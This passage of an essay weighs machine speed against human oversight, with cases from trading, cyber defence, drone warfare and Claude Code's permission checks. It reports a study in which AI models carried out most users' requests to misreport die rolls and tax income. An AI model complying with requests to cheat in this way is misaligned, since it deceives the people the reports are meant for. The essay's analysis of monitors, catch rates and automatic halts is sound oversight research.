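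The futures fell by more than 5 percent in under five minutes, until an automatic five-second halt gave buyers time to return. The disruption spread to individual shares, some of which traded at a cent and others at $100,000. Prices had mostly recovered by about 3 p.m.

Experts still dispute what caused the crash. The exchange's owner, CME, objected that the firm's orders made up less than 9 percent of trading while the program ran. In 2016 the British trader Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and placing large orders he meant to cancel, and prosecutors said this had contributed to the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) found that high-frequency traders hadn't changed how they traded as prices fell. That fits Scharre's concern, because the machines could make the crash worse just by trading as they did on any other day.

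In the game, this would increase the harm from accidents when both sides delegate. Suppose that accidents reduce an army's payoff by 4 if it delegates alone and by 22 if both do. Each army would then gain 6 by delegating alone, but if both delegate, each gets −22, which is worse than being the slower side. This is the game of chicken, in which each side tries to commit first so that the other has to back down. The armies would still compete to delegate, but the argument that a country must copy a rival that has already delegated would fail.

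Finance is only a partial guide to war. An exchange can halt trading and cancel the strangest trades afterwards, but no equivalent body oversees two armies, and nobody can cancel a missile strike. On the other hand, trading firms' computers interact all day, whereas two countries' weapons would seldom meet in peacetime.

### Exploitation times in cyber defence

The contributor to The Cipher Brief considers cyber defence an easier case than weapons, because mistakes there put fewer lives at risk. When someone discloses a flaw in a program, attackers race to exploit it before defenders can repair it. The contributor cites the Zero Day Clock, a tracker run by a coalition of cybersecurity researchers. By its count, the average time from disclosure to the first observed attack fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that the average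 will fall to an hour before the end of 2026 and to a minute by 2028.

These figures come from an industry that sells faster defences and gains when customers are alarmed. They also depend heavily on what the trackers count. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, put the average at 32 days in 2021 and 2022 and at 5 days in 2023, about three years ahead of the Zero Day Clock. Both trackers show a steep fall, which is probably real, but an operator shouldn't set policy by the exact number of hours. Such averages also cover only flaws that attackers used, and attackers never use most disclosed flaws.

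Cyber defence doesn't fit the game very well, since attackers are often criminals who won't hold back just because a hospital does. The defender only has to compare the harm that a person's review prevents with the harm the delay causes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an unrepaired flaw has a 1 percent chance of being exploited each hour, review takes six hours, and a break-in does 100 units of harm. The delay then causes about 5.9 units of harm on average. If 2 percent of repairs would cause a failure that does 50 units of harm, and the reviewer catches all of them, review prevents only 1 unit on average, so the operator should install repairs automatically. If the chance of exploitation is 0.1 percent per hour, the delay causes only 0.6 units and review is worth keeping. An operator could therefore automate repairs to systems that face the internet and keep a reviewer for the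 rest.

Bad repairs can be extremely expensive. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The company distributed such updates automatically and within minutes to keep up with attackers, so a single mistake reached everybody at once.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Competition also shapes how governments organise their forces. On 30 September 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread autonomous and robotic systems throughout the armed forces. He said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", whichever drones it uses (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to Military Times, he also complained that "the pace of war is changing faster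 than the process to support it", and wanted large numbers of cheap systems alongside the most advanced weapons.

Hegseth's complaint about pace concerns the months or years the Pentagon takes to buy and modify equipment, not the seconds someone takes to decide to fire. An army can buy cheap drones quickly and improve them every month while people still fly them, as Ukraine has done with most of its small drones. His reasons support delegation mainly because an army that wants a great many drones in the air may not have enough pilots.

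The Autonomous Warfare Command didn't yet exist in early December. Owen West, a former Goldman Sachs trader, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, lead Project Agincourt, the team preparing it. Their 30 November memo calls for the Pentagon to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Congress doesn't pass the laws they want, they expect Hegseth to delegate the powers he already has.

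Accounts differ on how much the Pentagon needs from Congress. Vincent writes that Congress must pass a law to authorise a new command of this kind. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create it under existing law and must notify Congress within 60 days, although the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander. Special powers over budgets and purchasing may need new legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed a similar Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, with more limited purchasing powers.

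Funding is also uncertain. According to Inside Government Contracts, the Pentagon's 2027 budget request included about $54 billion for its existing autonomous warfare group, which had previously received about $226 million. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration wanted $53.6 billion for drone production through a separate budget bill, a plan that House appropriators called "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate committee's bill included $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them.

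Most of the criticism dates from before September and concerns the Senate's proposal. In Responsible Statecraft's *Critics slam idea to create US combatant command for robots*, Justin Logan of the Cato Institute predicts that the command would act as "a sales team for robotics", and Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities expects it to duplicate existing work. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute thinks drones will become part of each soldier's equipment and don't suit central control. David Deptula of the Mitchell Institute, which receives money from weapons contractors, also fears that a central command would be slower to serve the commanders who need the drones most. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center warns that soldiers will lose the skill to fight without autonomous systems, and that the enemy will then disrupt those systems.

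West and Strasiser have answered some of this. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes their letter of 19 October, in which they promised not to "replace one bureaucracy with another" and to let commanders in each region choose their own mix of systems. They also said competitions, exercises and combat would determine which systems to expand. Such tests could show whether a drone works, but probably not whether a rival's drones would respond to it dangerously.

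### Whether delegation saves money

The new command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than you do. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, and common estimates for an Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone run from $20,000 to $50,000, so a defender who fires a Patriot at a Shahed spends 80 to 200 times as much as the attacker. But most of this advantage comes from the drone's cheap airframe and engine. A Shahed usually flies to coordinates entered before launch, so its makers achieved the saving with very little autonomy.

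The usual claim about cost is that machines replace paid staff. The saving depends mainly on how many hours a week the operator needs someone in the seat. Filling a seat around the clock takes about 5.2 people, as calculated earlier, which costs $312,000 a year at an illustrative wage of $60,000. If one supervisor can look after six machines, each machine still needs about 0.9 of a person, so it saves about $260,000 a year. For a seat that someone fills only 40 hours a week, the same machine saves about $62,000. Delegating reduces total costs only if the extra equipment, software and repairs cost less than the saving in wages.

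This helps explain why mining companies in remote parts of Australia, where wages are high and trucks run day and night, were among the first to use driverless trucks. Rio Tinto says its driverless trucks each worked about 700 hours more than its other trucks in 2017, and that loading and hauling cost about 15 percent less. These are the company's own figures, but it has kept buying such trucks, which suggests that it believes them.

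Independent comparisons tend to find that removing the crew saves less than one might expect. In *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), the Congressional Budget Office compared the unmanned Global Hawk with the Navy's crewed P-8 patrol aircraft. The Global Hawk cost about $18,700 per flying hour to run, 37 percent less than the P-8's $29,900. When the office included the cost of developing and buying the aircraft, the difference fell to 17 percent. The two aircraft also do somewhat different jobs. Because people on the ground direct the Global Hawk, the comparison mostly shows the savings from taking the crew off the aircraft.

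The Department of the Navy expects uncrewed systems to reduce its operating costs. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Navy planned to spend more than $4 billion on uncrewed vessels over five years, but that its shipbuilding plan did not include the full cost of developing and operating them. The Navy may save money, but nobody can check this until it counts those costs.

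Operators can also save less from automation than they expected. In a 2018 survey of container ports by the consultancy McKinsey, people in the industry expected automation to cut operating costs by 25 to 55 percent and raise productivity by 10 to 35 percent. Costs had fallen by 15 to 35 percent, but productivity had also fallen, by 7 to 15 percent. If a port's operating costs fall by 25 percent while it handles 10 percent fewer containers, each container costs only about 17 percent less to handle (0.75 ÷ 0.9 = 0.83), and the port still has to pay for the machinery.

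Something similar happened with AI tools for programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation METR, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks in total, each randomly assigned to be done with or without such tools. The programmers took 19 percent longer with the tools but believed afterwards that they had been 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved a lot since early 2025, so the 19 percent figure is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a good reason to measure time and cost before accepting an operator's impression of them.

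### Blame and cheating through a machine

Operators may hope that delegating will protect their reputation. An official who refuses a benefit can point to the software, and a commander can say that the weapon chose the target. There is some evidence that this works when the delegate is a person. In an experiment by Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), people could divide money unfairly themselves or let somebody else do it. When the delegate made the unfair choice, those who lost out mostly punished the delegate rather than the person who had delegated.

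Delegating might also make it easier to do wrong, because people can avoid saying exactly what they want. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a die in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program in one of three ways.

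| How the person reported | What the person had to do | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without a machine | Report each roll | About 95% |
| By rules | State which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| By examples | Choose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest data to train the program | About 50% |
| By a goal | Turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

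A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, found almost the same percentages among those who did. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of cheating. Someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the method to the machine, and can more easily deny having asked for a lie than someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6". This can't be the whole explanation, since honesty also fell by about 20 percentage points among people who had to spell out each lie.

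The dial may exaggerate the effect. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so random choices would have counted as honest 14 percent of the time, about as often as the participants' choices did. Some participants may have chosen a middle setting as a sensible compromise without thinking of it as cheating. Köbis and colleagues got similar results when they relabelled the ends of the dial and when they analysed the reported numbers instead of the three categories. A real effect is therefore likely, but its size is less certain than the fall from 95 to 15 percent suggests.

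Later studies used written instructions. In one, which used a die task, 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and for an AI model, and asked for about as much cheating from one as from the other. In this task and another about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out about 25 to 40 percent of the requests for full cheating, even though they lost money by refusing. The AI models carried out about 95 percent of these requests in the die task and 60 percent in the tax task. Adding a warning that prohibited false reports to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most, while general reminders about honesty did much less for most of the models. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

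The experiments don't show that people delegate to escape blame. When participants had a choice, about half delegated, regardless of the kind of instruction they had to give. Köbis and colleagues had expected more to delegate when they could be vague. After both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74 percent of participants in the later studies said they would rather do it themselves. No one in the die task risked blame from a victim or an employer, and the questions about participants' feelings produced no clear pattern. The results are much better evidence that people ask for more dishonesty once they delegate than that they delegate to escape blame.

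The die-task results are also weak evidence about how often professional operators would cheat. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and nobody could earn more than 60 cents from the die. A bank or an army has auditors, lawyers and records of what it told its machines to do, which should discourage cheating, but it may also have millions of dollars or a battle at stake, which could encourage it, and the die task can't show which matters more.

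Two of the findings probably carry over to organisations. Professional operators often give software a goal such as higher profit, which resembles the dial. Köbis and colleagues mention a program for setting rents that its makers advertised as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price" and that was involved in unlawful price fixing. A landlord who used it would never have had to propose price fixing to anyone. Organisations also rely on employees to refuse some improper orders, as most of the human agents did at their own expense. An operator who replaces those employees with a machine loses that check, even if the only aim was to save money.

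## The trade between speed and oversight

Many operators who delegate work to a machine still have a person approve its actions beforehand. Approval takes time, and operators often delegate to save time. Whether a review is worth the delay depends largely on how many harmful actions the reviewer stops, a number that operators tend to assume rather than measure.

Oversight is a person's ability to understand, stop or correct what the system does in time to affect the outcome. An approval button gives someone the authority to stop the system, but not the understanding or time needed to decide whether to stop it.

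### When a review is worth the delay

Suppose a machine proposes actions and a reviewer can refuse them. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *H* the harm it would do, and *B* the benefit of a good action. The reviewer stops a share *c* of the harmful actions (the catch rate) and wrongly refuses a share *f* of the good ones. The delay costs *D* per action, including the reviewer's pay.

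Without a review, the average result of an action is (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *H*. With one, it is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *B* − *p* × (1 − *c*) × *H* − *D*. The second result is better when

*p* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* + *D*

The left side is the harm that review prevents, and the right side is the harm from wrong refusals and lost time. If the reviewer needs longer than the decision window allows, as with a ship's close-in gun, *D* includes the damage that the late action fails to prevent, and review is almost never worthwhile.

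The catch rate is usually the hardest of these numbers to find. An operator has a record of the actions that reviewers refused, but may never learn about the harmful ones they approved.

### A test of 1,053 reviewers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has tried to measure the catch rate for its programming agent, Claude Code. The agent used to ask users for permission before running most commands. In August 2026 the company began replacing these requests with an automated check for many customers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the experiment behind the change.

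A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to do programming work with the agent. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command, while the automated check stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent).

People caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed the same. The drop resembles the vigilance decrement, but the later group may also have been more careless from the start, because testers who click fastest probably reach their fiftieth request soonest.

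In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent if one command in 1,000 were harmful. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent shows them before starting work. Many of these rejections probably reflect a preference for a different design, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how often users catch problems. Still, the difference between the two rates suggests that people read plans more carefully than commands.

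Anthropic was testing its own product and was about to make the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment on code that wasn't theirs, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what for. A programmer guarding an employer's database would have more reason to read each command, but would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers did to match the check. Anthropic's account also omits the rate of wrong refusals, *f*, for both the testers and the check. A reviewer can reach any catch rate by refusing enough commands, so the 89 percent means less without the rate of wrong refusals.

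The company's data from real use show the same pattern as the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

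People also avoid reviewing. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the agent's command-line version had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. If a quarter of all actions skip review, a catch rate of 13.6 percent among reviewed actions falls to about 10 percent overall.

### The condition in numbers

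For an illustration, suppose that one command in 1,000 is harmful, that a harmful command does $5,000 of damage, and that a good one is worth $10. A person takes 30 seconds to review each command at $60 an hour, which costs 50 cents, and the automated check costs one cent. Both wrongly refuse 1 percent of good commands, which adds about 10 cents. (All these figures are invented. Only the catch rates come from the experiment.)

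| Reviewer | Catch rate | Harm prevented per command | Cost of review per command | Does the review pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person, early in the session | About 17% | $0.85 | $0.60 | Yes |
| Person, average | 13.6% | $0.68 | $0.60 | Barely |
| Person, after 50 requests | About 5% | $0.25 | $0.60 | No |
| Automated check | 89% | $4.45 | $0.11 | Yes |

Human review is worth its cost here only if the reviewer catches at least about 12 percent of harmful commands. Reviewers do this in the first part of a session but fall below it in the last part, when the review wastes money. The automated check has a much larger margin and would still be worth its cost if it wrongly refused 44 percent of good commands, though few users would put up with that.

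If a harmful command did $500,000 of damage, a reviewer who caught only 5 percent of harmful commands would still prevent an average of $25 of harm for each 60 cents spent. But the other 95 percent would get through, causing an average of $475 of damage per command reviewed, while the operator gains $10 per command. The condition shows only whether a review is better than no review. The operator also has to decide whether the action is worth allowing with a review in place, and in this case it clearly isn't.

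Adding a person to a good automated check may achieve very little. In Anthropic's experiment, people stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check let through. They would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. If each harmful command caused $5,000 of damage, each review by a person would prevent about three cents of damage on average and cost 60 cents. The damage per harmful command would have to exceed about $105,000 for the review to prevent more damage than it cost. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the live systems a business depends on.

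### Knight Capital and the cost of a slow stop

When nobody approves each action, a person may still be able to stop the machine after it has started doing harm. In that case

harm before the stop = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to stop)

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of about 45 minutes of faulty automated trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened. Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that signalled to this program when it had bought or sold enough, and it never retested the program. When customer orders meant for the new code reached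 the eighth server, the old program started up and had no way to detect when an order was complete. It sent out millions of orders in response to 212 from customers, and Knight traded more than 397 million shares.

The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. It didn't build up evenly, and part of it depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares. But at that average rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million.

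Knight could have noticed the fault before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named it, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. Soon after trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw an unusually large position growing on the firm's main risk screen. The screen fell behind when trading was heavy. It also raised no alarm and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to know them.

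Knight then took a long time to stop the system because its technicians tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which started the old program on those servers too. The firm had no clear instructions about when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Stopping a system takes longer if someone has to diagnose the fault first.

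Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the shares were piling up, but no automatic control enforced it. The firm ended with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion it had sold without owning them. Together these positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at $2 million could have acted within about a second. Because the account also held positions from other sources, a threshold that low might have stopped trading needlessly on normal days. A threshold of $100 million would still have stopped the buildup after about 40 seconds, with a loss of roughly $7 million.

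### The dispute over time to review a target

There is much less evidence about how well reviewers perform in war. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* describes the debate over how much human control is necessary as "overwhelmingly normative rather than empirical". The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, showed that the concern is serious but that little has been measured.

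Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) describes a commission hearing, much of which concerned software that proposes targets and leaves a person to approve the strike. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that one person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time, and said that AI had cut decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International argued that this makes it hard to tell afterwards whether anyone used real judgement. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment cautioned against blaming AI for every problem, because it can also help people verify intelligence and detect changes in satellite images.

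These are experts' opinions, and the testimony Military Times reports includes no measured catch rate. The commission also put on record a 2024 +972 Magazine article about Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. In it, unnamed intelligence officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli military disputes the article's description of how it chose targets.

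The hearing also covered a strike on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, in which a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, an October Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

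Most claims about AI's part in the strike come from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg about the Pentagon's internal investigation. As The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) retells it, an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that some staff expected Maven, Palantir's targeting software, to flag outdated intelligence, and that nobody from the teams responsible for limiting civilian harm had reviewed the site. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding its flaws, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

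| Claim | Basis | How firm it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An American missile hit the school | Fragments of the missile, and a statement by US military investigators that US forces were probably responsible | Well supported, although by October the Pentagon hadn't published its findings |
| The site had been a school for years | Satellite images and the school's own website | Well supported |
| US forces used Maven to help prepare targets in this war | Public statements by officials, and press reports | Well supported for the campaign as a whole |
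| Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes | People familiar with the investigation, unnamed | Alleged |
| Staff relied on Maven to catch outdated records | Unnamed officials | Alleged |
| Software chose the school as a target by itself | None in the available reporting | Not established |

The officials also blamed the order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or an average of one every 86 seconds. Staff can prepare targets in advance and many people can work at once, so that average doesn't show how long anyone had to review a target. In one 40-hour week, 25 people could spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets.

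The case for a fast review is weak when the target is a building, because it can't move and the attacker chooses when to strike. Suppose that one target in 1,000 is a misidentified building with 150 civilians inside, and that an hour's careful review of each target catches half of such errors. (These figures are invented.) Reviewing 1,000 targets would then take 1,000 hours and save 75 lives on average. The case for speed is much stronger for a missile launcher that may drive away in ten minutes.

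### Why extra time may not help

More time wouldn't have helped a reviewer who only reread the outdated record. A second check is valuable to the extent that it fails in different cases from the first. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a way to measure this for software, and it works for targets too. If *b* is the chance of an error in a particular case and *t* the chance that the reviewer misses it, the share of cases in which an error gets through is

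average *b* × average *t* + the covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive when the machine tends to err in the same cases in which reviewers tend to miss errors. Suppose that 1 percent of proposed targets are wrong and that reviewers miss 20 percent of the errors that testers plant at random. If the machine's errors and the reviewers' misses were independent, 0.2 percent of all targets would be undetected errors. But if most of the wrong targets come from old records that the reviewers also rely on, reviewers might miss 90 percent of them, which would raise the share to 0.9 percent. Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio divides the second share by the first, which gives 4.5 here. A ratio of 1 would mean that reviewers miss the machine's errors no more often than the planted ones.

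The ratio can rise even when the reviewer has separate information. Ghanem points out that a person who reads the machine's output before forming a view is no longer independent of it. This is one way automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, lowers the catch rate. An operator could reduce this bias by having reviewers describe what they see in a recent image before showing them the proposed target.

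### Iran Air Flight 655

Leaving the decision to a person doesn't guarantee a good decision. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Airbus airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew took it for an F-14 fighter. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

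The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. The displays gave the altitude as a number, so somebody had to compare successive readings to see whether it was rising. The crew radioed repeated warnings, mostly on a military frequency that the airliner couldn't receive. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role.

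The captain had enough time for someone to read out the altitude twice more, but he lacked an accurate account of what the ship's own equipment was recording. A rule about how sure he must be before firing couldn't protect the passengers when his certainty rested on a false report.

The case is also poor evidence that the machine should have made the decision. A program that fired only at descending aircraft would have spared the airliner, but one that fired at any unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings would have shot it down, probably sooner. The recordings support having a machine check the person. Software could have warned the captain that his order didn't match the track, or required him to confirm that he meant to fire at a climbing aircraft. Either would have taken a few seconds and left the decision to him.

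The Washington hearing opened with a case that ended better. In 2004, according to Military Times, the American squad leader Nick Ellison met two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk, Iraq. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic, and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison probably had less time than the captain of the *Vincennes*, but he could see a face, while the captain relied on what others told him about a symbol on a screen. The two cases suggest that an operator who keeps a person in the loop should consider what that person can see as well as how long they have to decide, though two chosen cases can't show how often people get such decisions right.

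### Keeping both speed and oversight

Operators can often oversee a fast system without approving each action. The alternatives differ mainly in when the person makes a decision.

When limits are set beforehand, people decide what the machine may do before it starts. Knight's servers could have compared outgoing orders with incoming customer orders, a control that the SEC found missing. This would have added very little time per order. But limits depend on the judgment of the people who choose them. Feldstein said that if commanders accept a certain level of civilian harm, the machine works within that decision. Mysyshyn added that AI wouldn't correct a rule that wrongly treated certain demographic traits as grounds for attack.

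An automatic halt stops the machine when something looks wrong, as the five-second pause did in the Flash Crash. It cuts the time needed to notice a fault and stop the machine to almost nothing, and people can then diagnose the fault while the machine does no further harm. It suits trading and most computer work, but if a ship's gun halts during an attack, the ship may be lost.

Slowing an autonomous system reduces the rate at which it can do harm. Knight Capital's servers made about 1,500 trades a second during their 45-minute malfunction. If a cap had held them to a tenth of that rate, the malfunction might have cost about $46 million instead of $460 million. But the cap would also have delayed legitimate orders every day, at a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Slowness is much less of a problem when nothing outside the system sets the pace, as when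 a robot has all afternoon to inspect a radioactive room.

Unlike an approval requirement, a veto window lets an action proceed after a fixed delay if nobody objects. If a supervisor checks the queue every 10 minutes and each action waits four minutes, the supervisor sees only 40 percent of the actions in time. A supervisor who recognises half of the harmful actions on sight would then catch 20 percent of them. A bank could hold large transfers for an hour to allow a veto, but even a four-minute delay would be useless against a missile and expensive in a market.

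In a sampled audit, reviewers examine a random share of actions after they have happened. If they check 1 percent, they can spend 100 times as long on each for the same pay, so 30 seconds becomes 50 minutes. If *s* is the share that they check and *c* their catch rate, the chance that they find at least one of *n* harmful actions is

1 − (1 − *s* × *c*)^*n*

An audit that samples 1 percent of cases and catches 90 percent of the faults in them has about a 60 percent chance of finding a fault that has done harm 100 times, and a 99 percent chance if it has done so 500 times. Audits are therefore useful for finding a repeated mistake in a fraud detection tool, but not for preventing a single catastrophe. Feldstein urged the Pentagon to conduct similar reviews after military strikes to determine whether AI-assisted systems had identified their targets correctly.

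Audits also help only if the operator looks beyond a single fault. Ten months before its trading collapse, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem without checking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

Reviewing a plan instead of each step replaces many small decisions with one larger one. If an agent runs 100 commands and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the review takes 50 minutes, and by the second half the reviewer might be catching 5 percent of the dangerous commands. The same person could spend 10 minutes reading a plan while still fresh. However, nobody seems to have measured how many harmful plans people catch, and a harmless plan can still lead to a harmful command. Plan review therefore needs limits that stop the machine when it departs from the approved plan, like the keep-out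 zones for Mars rovers.

| Form of oversight | Reasons for delegating that it suits | When it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits set beforehand | Speed, danger, a link that may fail | The machine can't detect that it has reached the limit, or people chose the wrong one |
| Automatic halt | Speed, competition, cost | Stopping is itself dangerous |
| Slowing the system | Danger, endurance | A threat or a rival sets the pace |
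| Veto window | Endurance, cost | Nobody looks in time |
| Sampled audit | Precision, cost | The harm is rare or irreversible |
| Review of plans | Endurance, a link that may fail | The machine departs from the plan, or the situation changes |

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, would match human control to risk. They would leave routine, low-risk work to the machine, have people supervise its proposals in moderate-risk work, and let it only assist in high-risk work such as surgery or the use of autonomous weapons. Close-in ship defence doesn't fit this scheme, because it is extremely risky and leaves no time for a person to decide. Ghanem's five criteria explain more of the differences: the consequences of an action, whether it can be reversed, how urgent it is, how easily someone can verify it, and how exposed it is to an adversary. A bank can return a payment it wrongly took,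 so it can audit later. Nobody can reverse a strike, so the checks have to come first, as approval or limits.

Ghanem also doubts that the second check always has to be a person. He thinks different models, fixed-rule analysers and mathematical proofs can independently check for the kinds of error they cover. He would still have people decide what the system is supposed to do, be accountable for it, and have the authority to halt it as a last resort.

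### What law and military policy require

Rules require different forms of oversight. American stockbrokers can send orders without a person approving each one, but the SEC's market access rule, in force since 2011, requires automatic controls that block orders above pre-set financial limits and orders that look mistaken or duplicated. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight had broken this rule. Aviation law gives the machine more authority by requiring pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even when it conflicts with a controller's order.

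The European Union's AI Act will require the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it, and must remain aware of automation bias. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes.

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The word "appropriate" allows for both a person who approves each shot and one who only switches the weapon on. The directive also calls for a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator, so people control it partly through limits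 set beforehand. It exempts some supervised systems that defend ships and bases from its special senior review, because they have to meet attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one.

A directive is policy, so the Pentagon can change it. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, complains in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that federal law doesn't clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing someone without real human control. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (2026) that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI in making them. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth has told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI doesn't make lethal ones. Even if that is true of every strike, it doesn't show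 how well those people could check what the software gave them.

The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. What is feasible depends on the time available, so a commander who speeds up an operation without need also reduces the checking that seems feasible. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, but according to Liu and Xu, it isn't yet part of international humanitarian law and has no agreed definition. One definition they cite would require people to be able to make informed choices in adequate time. In Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof says that everyone can support keeping humans in the loop while disagreeing about what it means in practice.

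Several proposals in Congress would change the American rules. The defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 stresses human judgement and responsibility but largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them and of military AI, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The House committee's version would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That would cover software that helps draw up target lists, where the error at Minab seems to have gone unnoticed. In October, negotiators were still working on a final text.

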